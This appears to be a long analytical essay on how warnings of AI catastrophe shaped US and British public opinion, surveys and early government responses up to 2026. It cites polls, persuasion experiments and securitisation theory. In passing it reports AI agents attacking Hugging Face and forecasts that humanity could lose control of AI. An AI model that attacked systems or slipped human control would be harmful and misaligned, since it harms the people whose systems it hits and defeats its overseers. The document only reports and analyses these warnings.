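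Two days after the election, METR published a report on Anthropic. It found, very roughly, that AI development there was moving twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the company's models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the report had to compete for space with the election news that dominated that week. It also says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive. A sceptic said the report left out too much, and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

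Warnings became more urgent that month. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The Business Times reported that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. It reports a consensus, even in the AI safety community, that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, though worth taking seriously for next year. It also describes that community as small and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other.

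Hilgartner and Bosk would expect people competing for attention to make their warnings more dramatic. These forecasters also had new evidence, so their sharper warnings don't prove they were seeking attention. Christiano's six months end in May 2027, soon enough for people to remember what he said.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, which he thought would need to last many years.

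Spector and Kitsuse's model predicts this kind of dispute, in which people who agree that a problem exists start to argue about whether the response is good enough. Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz published their arguments on personal websites and in newsletters, where most readers were probably already following the subject.

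## What opinion surveys show

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of how many people believe the warnings, but they are easy to misread. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run figures on AI are rare because most surveys measure opinion only once. Two polls with different questions can't show a trend, even if newspapers describe both results as fear of AI. The few questions that pollsters have repeated in the same words therefore deserve the most weight.

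### Concern about extinction since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Most of the later polls were smaller, with 1,000 to 2,000 respondents.

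| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the low point of 36% a year later. YouGov (2025) found concern rising again between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it almost back at its original level by the following spring. The ten-point fall and the nine-point rise that followed are both too large to blame on chance, since polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly four points.

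The trend depends on the starting date. Concern was unchanged between April 2023 and April 2026, but it grew by a quarter between late 2024 and April 2026. This rise began long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack cannot have started it. Concern did subside, as in a moral panic, but its later return does not fit a single short panic well.

Critics suspected that YouGov's first poll had primed people to worry, because respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later. It moved the question about risks to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. It also asked about eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The total was again 46%.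 Priming is therefore less of a concern in the spring 2026 poll, where the extinction question came last of the 30 that YouGov published, after a long list of other harms from AI.

The second poll also showed how easily people say they are concerned. Before it named any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it named causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons must also fear extinction. According to YouGov, this happens because naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion. Some of the 46% probably had a settled fear of AI, and others were probably just reluctant to dismiss a disaster that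 a pollster had raised.

### Liberals and conservatives

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In 2023, the right was at least as worried about AI as the left. In May, Business Insider reported that 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In August, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

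When YouGov asked in February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The parties therefore differed before the September warnings, although the warnings may have widened the gap.

The most likely explanation is that AI has become associated with Trump. He returned to office in 2025, backed rapid development and called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gave his supporters a reason to discount them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. Liberals have also become more hostile to AI in general. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 63% of Democrats said AI was bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Someone who dislikes AI because of its effect on jobs may be more willing to say it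 could end humanity. Both explanations fit the timing, but none of these polls asked people why they changed their minds.

Other questions produce a different pattern. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll from around the start of March 2026 in which 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Republicans may find losing control to AI more believable than human extinction.

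Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18% to 12%, when YouGov (2025) asked people that August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 19%. Many Democrats therefore had fewer choices left for AI, so the result does not show that Democrats feared AI less.

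The partisan divide over AI is still much smaller than the one over climate change. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from a September poll that views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

### General unease about AI

Journalists often illustrate stories about extinction with a figure from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and had already reached 52% in 2023.

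Pew's question is about ordinary life, so a person can be more concerned than excited because of jobs, privacy or schoolwork without having thought about extinction. Between 2023 and late 2024, YouGov's measure fell by ten points, while Pew's stayed at about half.

Most of the increase in Pew's figure among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. The figure has kept rising among adults under 30, 55% of whom are now more concerned than excited. The share of this younger group who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next two decades also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

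Other general questions show a sharper turn against AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in under a year, to 55% in March 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a smaller rise in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Pew's answer options may partly explain why Pew's results changed less, since people who feel concern and excitement equally can grow both more worried and more impressed without changing their answer.

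### How wording makes headlines

Several pollsters asked about AI in September and October 2026, and the results look as if they came from different countries.

| Poll | Interviews or release | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they have not |
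| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Released in October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Politico reported that 63% of Americans thought AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure combines three groups, ranging from people who saw a moderate risk to people who thought destruction almost certain. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the separate figures, which show that 37% considered the risk significant or worse. Politico could therefore have reported from the same poll that 63% did not consider the risk significant.

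Other outlets reported the result as stronger than it was. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 63% of Americans believed in the likelihood of an "AI apocalypse", and Landymore (2026) titled an article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. When YouGov let people choose words for their feelings about AI that spring, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was closer to the answers people gave.

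The 73% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much higher than the 45% YouGov found in spring. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a far weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end", so it is harder to deny. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving those people out of both polls would shrink the gap from 28 points to about 20. The rest could come from the wording, the interview method or a real change in opinion between April and September.

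When polls ask people to endorse a stronger claim, the figures are lower and more consistent. In Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or worse, close to the 33% who told ABC and the *Post* that the risk was high. In an earlier poll of registered voters, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely. These results suggest that about a third of Americans think extinction by AI may well happen, and that a larger group will not rule it out.

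Reporters made a similar mistake in 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Business Insider dropped the word "could" and wrote that 61% believed AI "poses an existential threat". The questions were too different for this 61% and Politico's 63% to show that opinion stayed the same for three years.

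Some people who worry about human survival are thinking of humans misusing AI. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS also found more worry about human misuse. The warnings from Anthropic's staff in September were mostly about losing control of AI, so Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure how many people accept those warnings.

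Support for slowing AI down also depended on the answer options. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered more options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when that is an option.

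### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. Measuring whether these warnings changed opinion would require polls that asked the same question before and after those dates. Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac all published polls showing high levels of concern later that month, but high concern afterwards doesn't show that the warnings increased it.

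In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It was the highest figure since the pollsters first asked the question in March. But if the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

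Quinnipiac asked twice whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. In mid-March, 55% expected more harm, and in the September poll 53% did. The share did not rise, even though the July attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter also came between the two polls.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People often exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the warning still seems to have reached most Americans. If it had changed many people's general view of AI, these figures should have moved more.

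It may have changed their view of extinction instead. Neither repeated question mentions extinction, and people can become more afraid of future AI without changing their view of its effects today. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives do concern extinction, but they compare September 2026 with 2023, and national concern had already recovered by April 2026.

Some evidence points the other way. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But concern may have been rising since the year before, as it was in YouGov's extinction series, so this title alone does not show that the warnings caused the rise.

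The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) may provide a better test. It asked more than 1,300 adults from a probability-based (randomly recruited) panel the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. A third round would show whether opinion changed after the summer, but it couldn't separate the effects of the different events in between.

### Agreement without priority

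Salience is how readily people think of an issue and how highly they rank it, and polls about belief do not measure it. Open-ended questions measure it best, because the pollster does not mention AI first. Most polls on AI instead use lists, which remind people of it and probably exaggerate its salience. AI catastrophe ranks low even on these lists.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

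By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. They were roughly a third of those who gave AI priority, so most of that group must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres. Politicians who see AI rising in lists of important issues should not assume that voters are thinking about extinction.

Still, "don't care" is too strong, because someone limited to two choices might pick the cost of living and healthcare and still care a good deal about AI. People may also leave out a danger because it seems distant or they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its October poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial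 intelligence is developing too fast*. One driver can't represent the public, but his answer shows how a person can take the danger seriously without making it a priority.

AI also ranks below several other possible causes of extinction. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, where people could choose three, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of a volcano or tsunami. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many of those concerned apparently thought other disasters were more likely.

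Human extinction also ranks below other harms from AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction came last of the dangers reported, at 33%. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes. Of the 15 other harms listed, bias had the smallest share of people very concerned, at 37%.

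These comparisons show that a majority in a poll about extinction does not amount to a public demand for action on it. They don't show that people have ranked the dangers wrongly, since it is reasonable to worry more about something that is already happening, and a list of probabilities leaves out how much worse extinction would be.

Evidence about voting is even weaker, because the November exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people oppose largely for other reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

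### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so polls of them are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. When Pew asked its general question about AI in 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited. The figure was 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. South Korea's low figure fits Kim and Jung's finding that business and investment were prominent subjects in Korean news and readers' comments.

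In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing unease in September 2026, the same week as several public warnings. A rise in both countries would make Trump less convincing as the only explanation, at least for general worry about AI. But YouGov's survey and Pew's international question cover broader concern about AI, not fear of extinction specifically.

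### Why the causes are hard to find

Even a well-measured change in opinion can have several causes, and a national percentage cannot show how much each contributed. Pew's figure rose most between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the growth in AI news and the open letters. The recovery in YouGov's series after 2024 came as more people used AI, more people expected it to eliminate jobs, and Trump began supporting the industry.

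In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Slovic's work on familiarity and fear would suggest the opposite. But age could explain much of this difference if young people also used AI more, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about extinction also does not make people reject AI. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected it to have a positive effect on society.

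Pollsters can test whether an argument changes opinion by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. YouGov did this in its second poll of April 2023, which asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Among respondents who saw only the proposal, 57% supported it. Others first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in a letter citing "profound risks", and 61% supported it. A third group also read critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits, and 60% supported it. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is seven or eight points, so the warning and the reply may have had no effect, or a moderate one that the poll was too small to detect.

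## What experiments show about the effect of warnings

YouGov's 2023 test of the pause proposal had too few people in each group to detect a small effect. Researchers have since run larger experiments on warnings about AI catastrophe, and some studies that compare people's answers before and after a warning. Experiments with a control group are better evidence, because both groups are exposed to the same news.

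### Catastrophe headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, a set of three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered each experiment, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the subject would differ between groups but the writing style would not.

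In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that answers to this question could mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June, they asked all three questions.

The catastrophe headlines raised participants' belief that AI can cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. When the June participants used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range.

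Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, on average three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The adjusted p-values in the table account for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
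| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
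| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

People who had just read about extinction in the February experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, but it did not have that effect on these readers.

The best evidence that catastrophe warnings distract people from immediate harms comes from the May experiment, in which catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051), but the stronger reason to doubt it is that the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging from the June p-value, the true effect on those participants was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the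 one in May is unlikely. The two results may not be strictly comparable, because half of the May participants were British and each rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

The June participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of both about equally. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates the impact of mass unemployment at 9 can rate the end of humanity only one point higher.

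These experiments cannot test whether warnings divert money or lawmakers' time. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased software, because a high rating for one doesn't limit the rating for the other. But a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, and Hilgartner and Bosk counted legislatures among the arenas with limited capacity. Officials could also change their priorities without any change in public opinion, because they hear directly from experts and lobbyists.

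To learn how warnings about extinction affect the resources given to present harms, researchers could track grants, hearings and staff time as the warnings became prominent, and estimate what would have happened without them. They could also show different headlines to legislators' staff or grant-makers and ask each person to divide a fixed budget. Either study might find that alarm about extinction also increases funding for work on present harms.

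Some members of the public do treat concern as limited. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

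On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions at the start and end of the evening.

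Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one the second time and six gave a lower one.

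People who had previously heard the least about the subject changed their minds most. The average rise was 12 points among the 15 who had heard a little, 10 points among the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

This pattern makes sense, because arguments should have more effect on people who have never heard them. But newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker or a room full of people who seem to agree. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they take as evidence of a real change in belief. They may be right, but a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its claims are true.

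The audience was very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 completed only the first questionnaire. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second one, the measured average rise would be too high.

The study also had no control group. Outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in one evening, so the event probably caused the change in answers. But nobody can tell how much came from the arguments and how much from social pressure or from answering the question again. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and social pressure, and the questionnaires were anonymous. An independent study that randomly assigned people to this talk or a different one would provide much stronger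 evidence.

### Experts who read a warning

Ten self-described experts are too few to show whether experts resist warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field had emailed 1,090 people, and the roughly 10% who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

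Participants rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings: a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction.

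Only 87 people continued past the reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and those who read Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like those who read the *Wired* article. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, in which some see AI as a controllable tool and others see it as an uncontrollable agent. But with about 22 readers per passage, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. Experts may be hard to persuade, or a few minutes of reading may have had a small effect that the study missed.

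Field also suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two theses behind Bostrom's paperclip example. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how to control it.

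Some of the experts objected to what they read for specific reasons that repeating the warning would not address. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

### Which messages make people want to act

People can believe a warning and not act on it, as Liu and Zhang found with AI health advice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction are a poor way for campaigners to get people to sign petitions and contact politicians.

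Their main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find which were most likely to make people do something such as sign a petition. Participants saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the best and worst in each, so they could not rate every message as important, as they could on a rating scale. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last, below those about inequality and mental health.

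According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and other messages about extinction might have scored higher.

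The survey ranks the themes but does not show how many people each one would motivate to act. Focus group participants cared about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. That weakens the case that talking about jobs would mobilise them. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, which shows that people do not dismiss every warning about mass death.

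Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. It also uses Google data, which show few searches for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement but a large rise in searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, when the press covered the death of a 16-year-old. Searches reflect curiosity, which may have little to do with what people would campaign for. The data also predate the warnings of 2026.

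The rest of the paper is advice to campaigners. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues assume that the public ought to be mobilised. They recommend campaigning about jobs and children, then using the pressure on politicians to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They say the environmental movement similarly combined concerns as different as air quality and biodiversity. The message test provides no evidence that pressure over jobs and children would win these broader measures. The researchers accept that such a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

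### Messengers and examples

In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women to test scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

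In August the firm replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, an event most participants had not heard of. The firm reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering. This is what one would expect of a signal event, and it fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people need a concrete example.

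This is weak evidence, though, because the firm changed several things at once. It also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary omits the scores and the number of participants. A proper experiment would vary the messenger and the incident separately. In July, participants supported the six regulatory policies in the script whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, and that finding may matter more to campaigners.

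A poll of about 570 Americans also gives reason to doubt that experts' warnings persuade people. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates. The text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, while participants had started with an average of 24%, so one reader of the results suggested that they may have taken the experts' figure as a reason to worry less.

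One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an argument changed anyone's mind. In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate before and after reading, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and how people entered their answers affected how often they changed them.

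Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds can give a very different impression of the effect of warnings. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes on educational material. But people who have just read a warning may say this because they feel it is the expected answer.

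### Counterarguments, disagreement and backfire

Experiments that present a warning alone may overstate its effect in a real debate, because people rarely hear only one side of the debate about AI. In AI Impacts' first round, which listed counterarguments with each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first round was tiny and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to the rounds.

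The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but its estimates still rose. Soares was there to answer those counterarguments, while nobody answered the ones in the poll, so whoever speaks last may have an advantage.

Kasperson and colleagues expected public disputes between experts to increase concern. The counterarguments in the poll seem to have reduced it, but reading objections is different from learning that experts disagree. A direct test would tell some participants that most AI researchers fear a catastrophe and others that researchers are divided. The closest evidence concerns positive messages about AI. In two preregistered experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found that messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages made people think that scientists agreed, which made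 them more hopeful and, in turn, more supportive. It would be hard to use this method honestly to warn about extinction, because experts disagree about that risk.

A warning backfires if it leaves people less concerned than they would have been without it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk about extinction to backfire because people defend themselves against reminders of death. In contrast, Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines made participants more worried on average, though a minority may still have reacted against them. The falling estimates in AI Impacts' first round are not clear evidence of backfire, because the counterarguments gave people a reason to worry less.

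Warnings can also fail by leaving people unsure what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about health chatbots lowered trust without making people more confident about when to rely on the chatbots. One participant misread an example about privacy as proof that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Individuals can at least follow advice about chatbots, while a warning about extinction usually calls for action that only governments and companies can take.

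### How long the effects last

None of these studies shows that a warning's effect lasts beyond the session in which people encountered it. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant in only one experiment. At Harvard, people gave their second answers about an hour after their first. Field lists the lack of long-term follow-up among the study's limitations. Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by asking the same people again a few weeks later without repeating the warning.

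None of these experiments tested fatigue by giving the same people new warnings week after week. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect each warning to have less effect than the last, whereas in an availability cascade repetition would increase the effect.

Until someone measures whether the effects of warnings fade or accumulate, the experiments can explain little about the polls. If the effect of five headlines fades within days, a poll taken two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation could miss it completely. If the effects accumulate, several years of warnings may have changed opinion by far more than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

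## How governments took up the claims, 2023 to 2026

A government can respond to a warning by passing a law, spending money or ordering a company to switch something off. It can also lower concern by vetoing a bill or telling people not to worry. Official documents show when governments made these choices, so readers can compare how governments described the danger with what they required anyone to do about it.

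### Security as a kind of claim

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that issues become security issues when people successfully present them that way. An official declares that something valuable, such as a state or a species, may not survive, and asks for permission to break the usual rules to protect it. If the audience (often legislators or voters) accepts the claim, the government can take measures it could not otherwise defend, such as acting in secret or bypassing parliament. The three scholars called this securitisation and mostly considered it a failure of normal politics, because an emergency makes objections look irresponsible.

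The theory's condition is met when people accept the threat so fully that an exceptional measure would seem legitimate, even if the government never takes one. Such acceptance is hard to observe, so it is easier to apply the stricter test of whether any government acted outside ordinary procedure because of the catastrophe claim.

A claim that all of humanity is under threat is about as strong as this type of claim can be. But in this theory, a threat to one country's independence is also "existential", so an official who warns that China might win the AI race can use the same kind of argument to demand faster development.

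### London and Washington in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October 2023. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said he would not rush to regulate. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models but had no legal power to demand access to them.

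Six days later, governments including those of the United States and China agreed the Bletchley Declaration. In the text published by the UK government, they named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of catastrophic harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address, but did not mention extinction. The declaration committed them to research and further meetings, and placed no duty on any company.

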